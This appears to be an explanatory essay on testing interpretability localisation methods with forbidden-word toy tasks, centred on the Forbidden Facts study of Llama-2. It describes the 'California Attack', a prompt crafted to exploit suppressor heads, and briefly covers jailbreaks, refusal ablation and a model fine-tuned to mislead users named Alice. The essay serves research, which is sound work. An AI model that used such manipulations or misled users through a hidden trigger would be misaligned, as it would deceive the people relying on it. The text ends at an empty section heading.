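# Toy tasks for validating interpretability localisation methods in language models

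## What does it mean to localise a behaviour, and why test the methods on a harmless one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. Its developers design the training process but not the calculation that results, so when a chat model refuses a request, nobody can simply look up which part of the network produced the refusal. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find out. One of its basic jobs is localisation, which means identifying the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers have many methods for this, and the methods do not always agree. Before anyone relies on one to find the parts behind a safety behaviour, it makes sense to test it on a harmless behaviour that is easy to check, which researchers call a toy task.

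Forbidding a word makes a convenient toy task. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) instructed Llama-2, a family of chat models from Meta, to complete a factual sentence truthfully without using a certain word. For the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", forbidding "California" rules out the correct answer, while forbidding "Florida" does not. The two prompts differ by only one word, but the model is far less likely to answer "California" when it is forbidden. Some part of the network must account for this difference, and localising the behaviour means finding that part.

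### From prompt to next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position, and the rest of the model works by adding to it.

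The additions come from a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads. A head gives a weight to every position up to and including its own, collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at its own position. This is how the vector at the end of the prompt can come to carry information about a forbidden word that stands much further back. The other block is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the result through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix before adding the outcome to the stream. The values just after the non-linear function are the activations of the neurons. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer amounts to:

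x_mid = x + (sum of the heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the model draws its next token from them.

Each block only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Wang and colleagues used this to count 1,057 components in the smallest Llama-2 model: 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), 32 MLP layers and the starting vector. These may not be the right pieces to divide a model into, because single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some researchers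 therefore use finer units, or study the connections between components. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour.

### Changing the model, or only reading it

Ablation is the bluntest way to test whether a component matters. A researcher sets the component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and runs the model again. If the model now answers "California" despite the instruction, the component was involved in the suppression. But the component may never output zero in normal use. In that case, setting it to zero gives the rest of the network input unlike anything it received in training, and researchers may learn little about the component's ordinary role from the resulting damage.

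Activation patching avoids this problem by using a value from a real run. The researcher runs the prompt that forbids "California" and stores one head's output, then runs the prompt that forbids "Florida" with the stored output in place of the head's own. If the probability of "California" falls, the head carries part of the suppression. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) calls such interventions the gold standard for localisation, but they are slow because every component needs its own run of the model.

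Attribution patching is a shortcut. Let a be a component's activation in the current run, a′ its activation on the matched prompt, and M the quantity of interest, for instance the logit of "California". The estimated effect of patching is then

ΔM ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every component or connection at once. The estimate assumes that M changes linearly between a and a′, which is often false when a and a′ are far apart. A common fix is to average the gradient over several points between them. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for circuit analysis, recommends this version as the default.

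Learned masks turn the search into a training problem. Each component gets a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far it stays switched on, and an optimiser adjusts the numbers to preserve the behaviour with as few active components as possible. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) adapted a version of this method for finding circuits. That version rounds the final numbers to 0 or 1, and the components at 1 form the circuit.

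The remaining methods read the model's activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as which word the prompt forbids, from the activations at one place in the model. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by a token's unembedding vector, which gives the amount the component adds to that token's logit. The logit lens applies the whole unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, which gives the tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped there.

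What such readings can support is easy to overstate, above all with probes. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied models under an instruction to avoid a concept. The models avoided the words, but probes could still recover the concept from their hidden representations. A probe for "California" might well succeed in many layers, then, and its success would not tell a researcher which layer holds the word back. (Ramnauth and Scassellati also found that the prohibited concept continued to shape the text the models produced, but they needed experiments on the output to show it.)

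Direct logit attribution and the logit lens are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues list projections onto the vocabulary as correlational methods. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same operation as a measure of direct effect, which seems fair, since the component does add that amount to the logit. But it misses indirect effects. A head that works by changing what a later head attends to can be essential to the suppression and still add almost nothing to the logit of "California". In practice, researchers often use these and other methods that need little compute, such as gradients and probes, to draw up a shortlist, which they then test by intervention.

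### Why refusal and deception make poor test cases

If two methods for localising refusal return different lists of heads, there is no known correct answer to check them against, because researchers still disagree about what refusal looks like inside a model. One influential account ties it to a single direction, meaning one fixed pattern across the numbers of the residual stream. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that account. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) takes an intermediate view, that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant direction but also have parts specific to each type. Agreement with any one of these accounts would therefore not show that a method is correct.

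Labelling the outcome is also a problem, though for refusal it is a smaller one than it may seem. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, three annotators labelled responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which tests whether models refuse too readily. They agreed with one another on 89.7 to 95.3% of responses, and the disputed ones included answers that partly complied. Two annotators in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) agreed more often, on 183 of 185.

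Automatic judges are less reliable at deciding whether a model that did not refuse gave harmful help. The human annotators in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* agreed on that too, but the automatic judges matched them less closely than on refusal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judges' agreement with the human labels was 0.92 and 0.95 for refusal but 0.78 and 0.76 for unsafe compliance. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found the same pattern when it used two judges from different model families, which gave stable measurements of needless refusal but quite different ones of harmful compliance. The weakness of the automatic judges matters because localisation experiments can involve thousands of outputs, far more than people can read.

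The difficulty is greater with deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples of deception and honesty they would need. The label depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve, which cannot be determined from the text alone. In one of their examples, a model is fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It misleads Alice, but this may be only a trained reflex, and more annotators would not settle whether it counts as deception.

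In practice, laboratories also cannot freely share the prompts or outputs of refusal experiments. The prompts are requests that a model ought to refuse, and a successful ablation makes the model answer them.

### What a toy task has to provide

A forbidden string avoids most of this. Nobody is harmed whether or not a model outputs "California", and researchers can keep the rest of the prompt harmless too. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of forbidden words, Rana (2026) built 2,500 single-word questions and screened out offensive ones.

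A few lines of code can check whether the model used the forbidden word. Rana's program records a violation when the word appears as a whole word in upper or lower case, so "Paris" counts but "Parisian" does not. IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can verify, also includes forbidden words among its constraints, as does *IndicIFEval* (2026), its counterpart for 14 Indic languages. The rule in the prompt has to match the rule in the code. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the party game Taboo, the prompt also forbade words from the same root, which a whole-word check would miss. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) warns that such mismatches in IFEval can produce false passes and false failures.

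The model must also perform the task reliably, or there is no behaviour to locate. Wang and colleagues kept only facts that Llama-2 could answer correctly, because forbidding a word has no visible effect if the model would not have produced it anyway. Researchers also need to check that the model follows the rule. Rana found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, broke the rule in 5% of samples when it was otherwise unlikely to produce the forbidden word and in 44% when it was otherwise very likely to.

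The last requirement is a close contrast case, a matched prompt like the one that forbids "Florida". Activation patching and attribution patching both require one. Seth and colleagues think the work of building such pairs is the main practical reason researchers have limited circuit discovery to a few familiar tasks.

The prohibition also has to come from the prompt or from training. *Don't Say It!* compares forbidding words in the prompt with blocking their tokens during generation and with altering the model's internal representations. Blocking tokens would be useless for testing localisation, because if outside software removes "California" from the options, no component of the model has to suppress it and there is nothing to localise.

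Another reason to choose a sharply defined behaviour, according to Conmy and colleagues, is that a vague one is likely to yield a mixture of circuits that is hard to interpret. But even a sharply defined behaviour may involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) observes that these methods treat a task as just a dataset. They usually average scores over all the examples and return one circuit, so if a model suppressed place names and idioms through different mechanisms, the average would hide the difference. Sharkey and colleagues object more broadly to what they call streetlight interpretability. They argue that researchers have picked tasks because they are simple to study, which makes interpretability as a whole look easier than it is.

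### What counts as the right components

Even on a toy task, somebody has to decide what a correct answer is, and published studies use at least three standards.

The strictest is planted ground truth. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* that a discovery method can be validated only when the circuit is known in advance. They fine-tuned models to output a fixed phrase whenever the prompt begins with a trigger tag. To plant a circuit, they let the examples of a chosen behaviour change only a reserved group of the small units that fine-tuning had added, so a method that locates the behaviour outside that group is wrong. This ground truth is still incomplete, because it identifies the group but not which units within it produce the behaviour.

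Most models have no planted answer, so researchers usually check a localisation by ablating, or removing, components. They ablate the selected components to see whether the behaviour disappears, or ablate everything else to see whether it survives, which is a test of faithfulness. This works on any model whose internals are open to inspection, but the result depends on how the components are removed. Seth and colleagues print a sample run for GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, in which the same circuit of 46 components scores 0.97 on a patching test and 0.33 on an ablation test.

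The other standard is agreement with an earlier analysis. When Conmy and colleagues ran their automatic search on a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a date with a later year, it selected 68 of some 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But those researchers had relied on patching experiments and human judgement to identify the circuit, and Conmy and colleagues call their own measures imperfect. If the earlier researchers overlooked a component, a new method that finds it will score lower as a result.

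## What happened when researchers looked for the parts that stop a model saying a forbidden word?

The "California" and "Florida" prompts come from a study of how a model resolves two conflicting instructions. Developers train chat models to be both helpful and harmless, but these aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer such requests anyway, show that developers cannot reliably control which aim prevails. Wang and colleagues studied a harmless substitute, the conflict between telling the truth and obeying a ban on the true answer, and tried to reverse-engineer the parts of Llama-2 that enforce the ban. They ranked the parts but mostly failed to explain how they work.

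### The task

Each prompt opens with a system message, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. It describes an obedient assistant that answers truthfully, in one word and without punctuation, but may not say a forbidden word. The user's text is the unfinished sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the forbidden word is "California", the assistant cannot obey the ban and also answer truthfully, so Wang's team call the prompt competing. They call the matched prompt, which forbids "Florida", non-competing.

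Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, to follow instructions, but could not get reliable results from it. The smallest Llama-2 chat model, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did much better. Other researchers had already studied how models recall facts, so the team concentrated on the parts of the model that lower the probability of the forbidden word.

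Compared with forbidding a wrong answer, forbidding the right one cut the odds of the right answer more than 1,000-fold on average. If a model would otherwise say "California" with a probability of 96%, a 1,000-fold cut in the odds lowers that to about 2%. But Wang and colleagues kept only facts for which the ban reduced the odds at least 100-fold. That makes sense for tracing a mechanism, since weak effects are hard to trace, but it means the average doesn't measure how well Llama-2 obeys such bans in general.

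### Why the effect is measured in log-odds

If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the logarithm of that. Interpretability researchers more often compare probabilities or log-probabilities, but Wang and colleagues favoured log-odds and made them one of the three takeaways on their workshop slide.

Their reason is that the usual measures miss large changes at the extremes. If the probability of a word rises from 99% to 99.9999%, it moves by less than one percentage point and its natural logarithm by only about 0.01. But the odds go from 99:1 to about 1,000,000:1, and the log-odds from 4.6 to 13.8. This takes a large change in the model's logits, and therefore in the activations that produce them. Log-probabilities capture changes near a probability of 0 but are almost flat near 1. A forbidden-word experiment needs a measure that works at both ends, because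 "California" is close to certain under one prompt and unlikely under the other.

Log-odds also have a simple relation to the logits. If z_t is the logit of token t, the softmax function gives

log-odds(t) = z_t − log Σ_{s≠t} exp(z_s)

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. A component that lowers the logit of "California" by 2 and leaves the other logits alone therefore lowers its log-odds by exactly 2, whatever the starting probability. The same component would change the probability itself by a great deal in the middle of the range and by almost nothing at the ends.

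Wang's team also read these changes as evidence, in the sense of Bayes' rule. Suppose some news has probability a if a claim is true and b if it is false. Learning the news adds log(a/b), called the log Bayes factor, to the log-odds of the claim. The log Bayes factors of independent pieces of news add up. On this reading, each component of the model contributes a piece of evidence about the next word, and a researcher can ask how far the log-odds of "California" move when only that piece changes.

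### First-order patching

Let r_1 to r_1057 be the vectors that the 1,057 components of the smallest Llama-2 model contribute to the residual stream at the final position of the prompt. The probabilities for the next word are

softmax(W · N(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_1057))

where N is a rescaling step and W is the unembedding matrix. However the model suppresses "California", the suppression has to reach the output through at least one of these vectors. This is why Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the network.

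Their method, first-order patching, starts with one run of the competing prompt and one run of the non-competing prompt, and stores all 1,057 vectors from each. The researcher then takes the sum from the non-competing run, replaces one component's vector with its counterpart from the competing run, and calculates the probabilities again. The score of component i is the resulting change in the log-odds of the correct answer, averaged over the dataset:

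score_i = average of [ LO( r_i(c) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(n) ) − LO( Σ_j r_j(n) ) ]

Here c is the competing prompt, n is the non-competing one, and LO is the log-odds of the correct answer that a given sum produces. A strongly negative score means the component makes the correct answer less likely when the prompt forbids it.

"First-order" means that every other vector stays as it was. Ordinary activation patching reruns the layers after the patched component, so their outputs can change too. First-order patching does not rerun them, so, like direct logit attribution, it misses indirect effects. A head that only copies the identity of the forbidden word to the final position, for a later head to use, may score close to zero. Anything the model computes at earlier positions, such as the fact that "not allowed" applies to the next few words, does not appear in the ranking.

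A component that does the same thing under both prompts also scores zero. Both prompts forbid a word, so this would include a head that only detects that some word is forbidden. The scores measure only what changes when the forbidden word is the correct answer.

The scores also don't add up exactly, even with all the other vectors frozen, because the rescaling step depends on the whole sum and a component usually changes the logits of other words too. The Bayesian reading is therefore an approximation, but still a reasonable basis for a ranking. The calculation takes little compute because the two stored runs contain all the necessary data.

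### About 35 components out of 1,057

Replacing all 1,057 vectors at once turns the non-competing run into the competing one, which produces the full suppression. Wang and colleagues went down their ranking from the strongest suppressor and found that it took 35 components (28 attention heads and 7 MLP layers) to match that effect.

That is about 3% of the components. In an earlier analysis, Wang and colleagues found that the top 15 alone produced around 80% of the suppression. The full set has 41 components in that analysis and in their workshop abstract but 35 in the final paper, so it seems best to treat the number as approximate.

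The count of 35 also leaves out some components that suppress the word, because other components consistently made the forbidden word more likely when the prompt banned it. Suppose all the suppressors together lower the log-odds by 9 and the opposing components raise them by 2, for a net change of −7. The strongest suppressors alone will reach −7, so the weaker ones will not be counted. The 35 are therefore enough to reproduce the average effect, but this does not prove that each of them is necessary or that the others do nothing. One researcher suggested that the opposing components may be calibrating the output, for instance by keeping the forbidden word at a probability of one in a thousand when it would otherwise fall to one in a hundred thousand. If so, they could never make the model say it.

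The number hardly changed in larger models. Wang and colleagues needed 36 components in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter version. By the same way of counting, those models have 1,641 components (40 layers of 40 heads) and 5,201 components (80 layers of 64 heads). Their earlier write-up gives 10,570 for the largest model, but this is ten times the figure for the smallest and does not fit the architecture. In that write-up, they say the steady number suggests that larger models add new circuits rather than enlarging existing ones. Three models from one family are weak evidence for that, and the count does not show how complicated each component is.

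### What the heads were doing

After locating 35 components, the team wanted to explain how they worked. They focused on the 28 attention heads and set aside the seven MLP layers, because there was little earlier work on reverse-engineering MLPs to build on.

An attention head has two parts that researchers can study separately. One sets the attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position the head can attend to. The other, called the OV (output-value) circuit, determines what the head writes based on what it attends to. An ideal suppression head would attend to the forbidden word wherever it appeared and write a vector that lowers that word's logit.

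Wang and colleagues compared how much attention the ten most important heads and the remaining heads paid to the forbidden word. They also calculated a suppression score, which measures how strongly a head pushes down a word that it attends to. The top ten heads attended to the forbidden word, and some would push down anything they attended to. But these heads differed in both respects, so no single description covered them. Attention to the forbidden word is also not enough to explain obedience, since Rana later found it about as common when a model kept the rule as when it broke it.

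Wang and colleagues could not explain how the heads found the forbidden word. When they swapped the queries between competing and non-competing runs, the heads' attention to the forbidden word stayed the same. Changing the information about that word's position made no difference either. They concluded that the model must have some other, perhaps more complicated, way of finding it.

The query test is less informative than it seems. The ban comes before the question, and attention heads cannot attend to later tokens, so the key for "California" cannot contain information about the Golden Gate Bridge. If a head attends more strongly to a forbidden word when it is the right answer, the information about the answer has to come from the query. But matched prompts ask the same question, so both queries could carry the same answer, in which case swapping them would have no effect.

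Applying a head's OV circuit to the whole vocabulary shows which words the head suppresses most and least. Together with the attention patterns, this showed that, oddly, certain heads attended more to whole categories of words, such as countries, and that the strongest suppressor attended especially strongly to the word "California". Wang and colleagues did not fully reverse-engineer any single head or the whole circuit.

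### The California Attack

The researchers did understand the heads well enough to make them suppress a permitted answer. If a head makes the model less likely to say whatever word it attends to, and it attends to "California" whether or not the prompt forbids it, then mentioning California in the prompt should make the model avoid that word even when it is correct and permitted.

The test prompt forbids the word "floor", which is unrelated to bridges and which the strongest suppressor tends not to respond to. Llama-2 then correctly answers "California" with a probability of 96.3%. When Wang and colleagues added two words to the system message, so that it described an obedient assistant "from California", that probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the most likely response. The odds of the right answer fell about 120-fold. Actually forbidding the right answer lowered its odds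 more than 1,000-fold on average, so two innocuous words had a good part of the effect of an explicit ban.

The extra words could have changed the model's reading of the question in some way that didn't involve the suppressor heads, so the team intervened on the heads to test whether they caused the wrong answer. Patching just one of them partly restored the right answer, so that head does not fully explain the failure. In the earlier write-up, Wang and colleagues report that ablating the strongest suppressor was enough to make "California" the top answer again. This links a head from the ranking to a failure on a prompt that the ranking never used, which is better evidence than the ranking alone.

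The attack also worked with other prompts. In a prompt that described the assistant as "to Trump", the smallest model answered "Great" when asked for the 45th president of the United States. The California version also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model when the forbidden word was "table". But the team built these prompts by hand and found that the attack worked only some of the time. The examples show that the heads can misfire, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

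The team found no such attack for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4. They attributed the Llama-2 failure partly to practical difficulties, since the model needed several high-end graphics processors and was awkward to study with the available software. They could not inspect the internals of the two ChatGPT models to design an attack. I would not take these negative results as strong evidence that larger models suppress words by cleaner means.

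### Which copy of the model?

Studies like this depend on software that converts a published model into a form whose activations researchers can read and replace. Wang and colleagues found a faulty model conversion in their software. They also found that a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model hosted by an outside company produced "Bay" in response to the attack prompt, while their own copy produced "San Francisco", and they could not find a way to make the two match.

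"Bay" and "San Francisco" are both wrong, so the attack still works despite the discrepancy. But a ranking of components describes the copy the researchers ran, and a small error in conversion could change the activations without making the text obviously strange. TransformerLens, a widely used library for mechanistic interpretability, has since improved in this respect. It now keeps a model's original weights by default, so its logits and activations match those of the version on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Its older loader, which is deprecated but still available, altered the weights by default to make analysis easier.

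### Is there a simple explanation to be found?

After the California Attack, Wang and colleagues gave up hope of describing the whole suppression circuit and began to wonder whether a simple description existed. They proposed that some model behaviours might be computationally irreducible, Stephen Wolfram's term for systems, such as certain cellular automata, whose behaviour nobody can predict faster than by running them. An explanation faithful to the model has to account for both the attack and the cases where it fails, and they argued that an explanation covering all these quirks is unlikely to be simple.

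The researchers presented this as a conjecture. Proving that a behaviour has no short description is notoriously hard. They also acknowledged that their failure to attack the larger models counted against the conjecture.

One reader disagreed with the team's conclusion, arguing that the work was, if anything, a success for mechanistic analysis and the opposite of irreducibility. The team had studied the heads' attention, found a faulty heuristic, and used it to predict an error that they then observed. A heuristic can be a correct account of what the model does even if it is faulty.

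The team replied that whether understanding is possible depends on what the word means. They agreed that their own work showed it is possible if it means predicting some non-trivial aspect of behaviour. But if it means a description that always predicts the most likely next word and fits into a 100-page paper, they thought the attack was evidence against it, because they did not believe 100 pages could hold the rule for when the attack works.

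Part of the disagreement rested on a mistake in the paper. The reader had quoted the first version, which described the suppressor heads as showing "key semantic specificity", meaning they favoured correct answers over all other words. According to that version, the team had discovered a rule and derived the attack from it. In their reply, they called the passage an error. They had in fact searched exhaustively for the vectors that drew the most attention from the heads, and built the attack from the results. In the third and final version, dated 31 December 2023, Wang and colleagues instead describe the attention as "neither positionally nor semantically specific". The earlier claim still appears in their course write-up, so it is worth checking the final paper before citing the study for it.

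The correction weakens the reader's example, but I don't think it weakens the objection. A list of the words that trigger a head tells us less than a rule about correct answers, but it still came from inside the model and predicted a mistake. In its reply, the team also defends a weaker claim than the original conjecture. A behaviour that takes more than 100 pages to describe may be too messy for a person to understand without being irreducible in Wolfram's sense, since a long description can still be much shorter than the model.

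Wang and colleagues raised another possible reason for the failure. Heads and MLP layers may be the wrong units, and patching may be unable to recover the right description of the circuit. A mechanism that is simple in some other set of units could look like 35 unrelated heuristics when divided into heads and MLP layers. The study cannot establish whether this happened or whether the mechanism is messy in any set of units.

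*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites a "Complexity Gap Theorem", which states that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. If that is right, any short account of a large model will have exceptions, and the exceptions in the forbidden-word task do not suggest that this behaviour is unusually hard to explain. The paper also argues that a model's valuable abilities are the ones nobody can explain, though it says partial, local explanations still have scientific and safety value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the more hopeful view that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand, based on their own conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

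Wang's team drew a lesson that does not depend on who is right, which is that "understanding" is too vague a goal for interpretability research and that researchers should judge an explanation by what it helps them do. Two years later, Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar shift at Google DeepMind, where the mechanistic interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to measuring its progress on proxy tasks.

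## How should matched prompts be built?

Wang and colleagues found their 35 components by comparing a prompt that forbids "California" with one that forbids "Florida". If the second prompt had forbidden nothing, they would probably have found a different set, because activation patching detects only components whose output differs between the two prompts. It misses any component whose output stays the same, even if the model needs that component to answer.

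*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses short prompts about the Colosseum to show that the choice of comparison prompt affects which parts of the model patching finds. If the comparison prompt is about the Louvre, patching finds the parts that handle the landmark and recall facts about it. If it is the same sentence in Italian, patching finds where the model stores the language, but may miss fact recall, because the model may recall facts the same way in both languages. If it asks for the country instead of the city, patching finds the parts that determine which fact the model recalls. A researcher could describe any of these experiments as locating how the model knows where the Colosseum is.

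### Changing a name changes the question

One of the most studied tasks in the field, indirect object identification, uses sentences like "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Anna gave a book to". The right answer is "Tom", and even small models usually get it. A researcher can alter the sentence in several ways:

- "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to" makes "Anna" the right answer.
- "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Bob gave a book to" has no right answer, because neither Anna nor Tom appears twice.
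- "After Lucy and Mark had lunch, Lucy gave a book to" makes "Mark" the right answer.

Suppose one head raises the logit of every name in the prompt, and the researcher measures the logit of "Tom" minus the logit of the altered prompt's answer. If the altered prompt has Tom giving the book, the head raises "Tom" and "Anna" equally in both runs, so patching it has no effect. If the altered prompt is about Lucy and Mark, the head raises "Tom" in one run and "Mark" in the other, so patching it has a large effect. The researcher would then count the head as part of the mechanism, although it doesn't help the model choose between Anna and Tom.

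Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) similarly explain in *MIB* that if the altered prompt brings in a random name, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over that name, rather than simply producing it. Their benchmark for localisation methods has eight altered versions of each sentence. It also fixes which altered prompt goes with which original, since testing two methods on different pairs would address different questions.

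The choice of which words to alter affects the results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for three heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had identified as copying the right name to the output. When they altered the second mention of the giver (the "Anna" in "Anna gave"), patching missed most of them, but almost every version of the technique found all three when they altered the two names at the start of the sentence instead. They recommend trying several alterations if a prompt contains more than one important word.

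The choice of alteration matters less when all the options remove the same property. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of altered input for models that read protein sequences and detect repeated segments. The circuits differed in size, but those found with one kind of alteration were largely contained in those found with the others. The paper concluded that the choice affected how compact a circuit was more than which mechanism it captured. The lunch sentence is a harder case because each of its three alterations changes a different property.

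### What to compare a forbidden word with

A forbidden-word task has five obvious comparison prompts. The table compares each with the instruction "You may not say the word California." All the wordings are invented.

| Comparison prompt | Example | What patching can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | (sentence left out) | Anything that reacts to the ban, to the word or to the extra text | Little, but it mixes these together |
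| Another word forbidden | "You may not say the word Florida." | Components that suppress this word, and components that react to its presence | Components that only detect that there is a ban |
| Word mentioned, not forbidden | "You may now say the word California." | Components that detect the ban or carry it out | Components that react to the word whether or not the prompt forbids it |
| Word described, not named | "You may not name the state that contains Los Angeles." | Components that need to see the word itself | Components that work from its meaning |
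| Word required | "You must now say the word California." | Components that register whether the instruction is for or against the word | Components that respond to the word under either instruction |

Leaving the instruction out is the simplest choice, and it suits a study of the ban's total effect. Rana did this, asking each question with and without a sentence that banned the answer. But it can be misleading for localisation. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) describes an attempt to make models avoid a word by adding a vector to the residual stream. The researchers calculated the vector by comparing prompts that included an instruction to avoid the word with the same prompts without that instruction. Adding the vector made the model more likely to say the word, presumably because much of the difference came from the word's appearance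 in the prompt. Subtracting a vector calculated for the instruction to include the word had the intended effect.

Describing the forbidden word without naming it is useful for a narrower question. Both prompts forbid the same answer, so a component that responds to the meaning of the ban should act in both and drop out of the comparison. This only works if the model can identify California from the description, so the researcher has to check that the model still suppresses the answer.

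Requiring the word has the opposite problem because it both removes the ban and pushes the model towards the word. A component that promotes required words can then look as important as one that suppresses forbidden words. A condition's name may not show that it requires the word. For example, Ramnauth and Scassellati call one condition "direct mention", but its sample prompt tells the model to include a white bear, so it belongs with required words.

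Some of the logic problems in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) use a similar reversal. The model must pick the right one of two conclusions in the original prompt and the wrong one in the altered prompt. Both prompts have the same premises, so the pair seems better suited to finding neurons that handle "right" and "wrong" than neurons that carry out the deduction.

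Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using prompts with small differences to explore and a wide range of prompts to confirm. To study how a model suppresses a forbidden word, a researcher might start by comparing "California" with "Florida" to list candidate components. They might then ablate everything outside the list on a mixture of questions, words and instructions to see whether the model still suppresses the forbidden word.

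### A worked example

Forbidding "California" rather than "Florida" changes both which answer is banned and whether the word "California" appears in the prompt. Two more prompts can separate these two effects. The invented numbers below give the probability that a model answers "California" to the question about the Golden Gate Bridge, with the log-odds in brackets.

| | Instruction names "California" | Instruction names "Florida" |
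|---|---|---|
| Word forbidden | 0.02 (−3.89) | 0.90 (2.20) |
| Word merely mentioned | 0.95 (2.94) | 0.92 (2.44) |

The calculation takes three steps:

effect of forbidding = −3.89 − 2.20 ≈ −6.1

effect of mentioning = 2.94 − 2.44 ≈ +0.5

difference ≈ −6.1 − 0.5 = −6.6

Merely mentioning California makes the model slightly more likely to say it. The comparison with "Florida" therefore understates the ban's own effect, which is to reduce the odds of the model saying "California" 729-fold rather than 441-fold.

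Working down the columns gives the same result. Forbidding "California" instead of mentioning it shifts the log-odds of "California" by about −6.84. Forbidding "Florida" instead of mentioning it shifts them by about −0.25, which is the effect of a ban that is not about the answer. The difference is again −6.6. A researcher who compared only the two "California" prompts would count the effect of an unrelated ban as part of the suppression.

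The correction is small in this example, but it can be large. In the California Attack, merely mentioning the state cut the odds of "California" about 120-fold, though Wang and colleagues designed that prompt to have a large effect.

The same calculation with probabilities gives −0.88 for forbidding and +0.03 for mentioning, which makes the mention look negligible. Probabilities also hide the suppression of a word that is already unlikely, as Zhang and Nanda found on the indirect-object task. The right name had an average probability of 0.03 on the altered prompt, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. When they measured probability, they missed a head that worked against the right name, but they found it when they measured the difference between two logits.

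### Separating two heads

A researcher can apply the same subtraction to each component. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that patching gives these changes in the log-odds of "California":

| | Forbidding "California" rather than "Florida" | Mentioning "California" rather than "Florida" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that reacts to the word's presence | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Head that reacts to the prohibition | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

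These heads would tie in a ranking based only on the prompts that forbid a word. But one of them also lowers "California" when the prompt merely mentions it. The overall mention effect can still be +0.5, because other components may copy words from the prompt and raise "California" by more than this head lowers it.

Some heads do react to a word's presence. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analysed one in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. For "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes heads that lower the logit of a repeated name in models with 160 million,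 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In both studies, the suppression occurred without the prompt having to forbid anything.

Such a head would look like part of a mechanism for obeying bans. It would suppress "California" in the prompt that forbids it, because the word is both present and the likely answer. It would do little in the prompt that forbids "Florida", since that word is present but is not the likely answer.

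The subtraction would not always reduce such a head's score to exactly zero, because the head's reaction depends on how strongly earlier layers predict the word. If the ban has already weakened that prediction, the head will have less to suppress than it does when the prompt merely mentions the word. Its score would then be positive, and it might appear to oppose the ban when it is only reacting to the weaker prediction. A score near zero is therefore good evidence that a component is not specific to the ban, but a small positive score needs further investigation.

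### Rules for building the pairs

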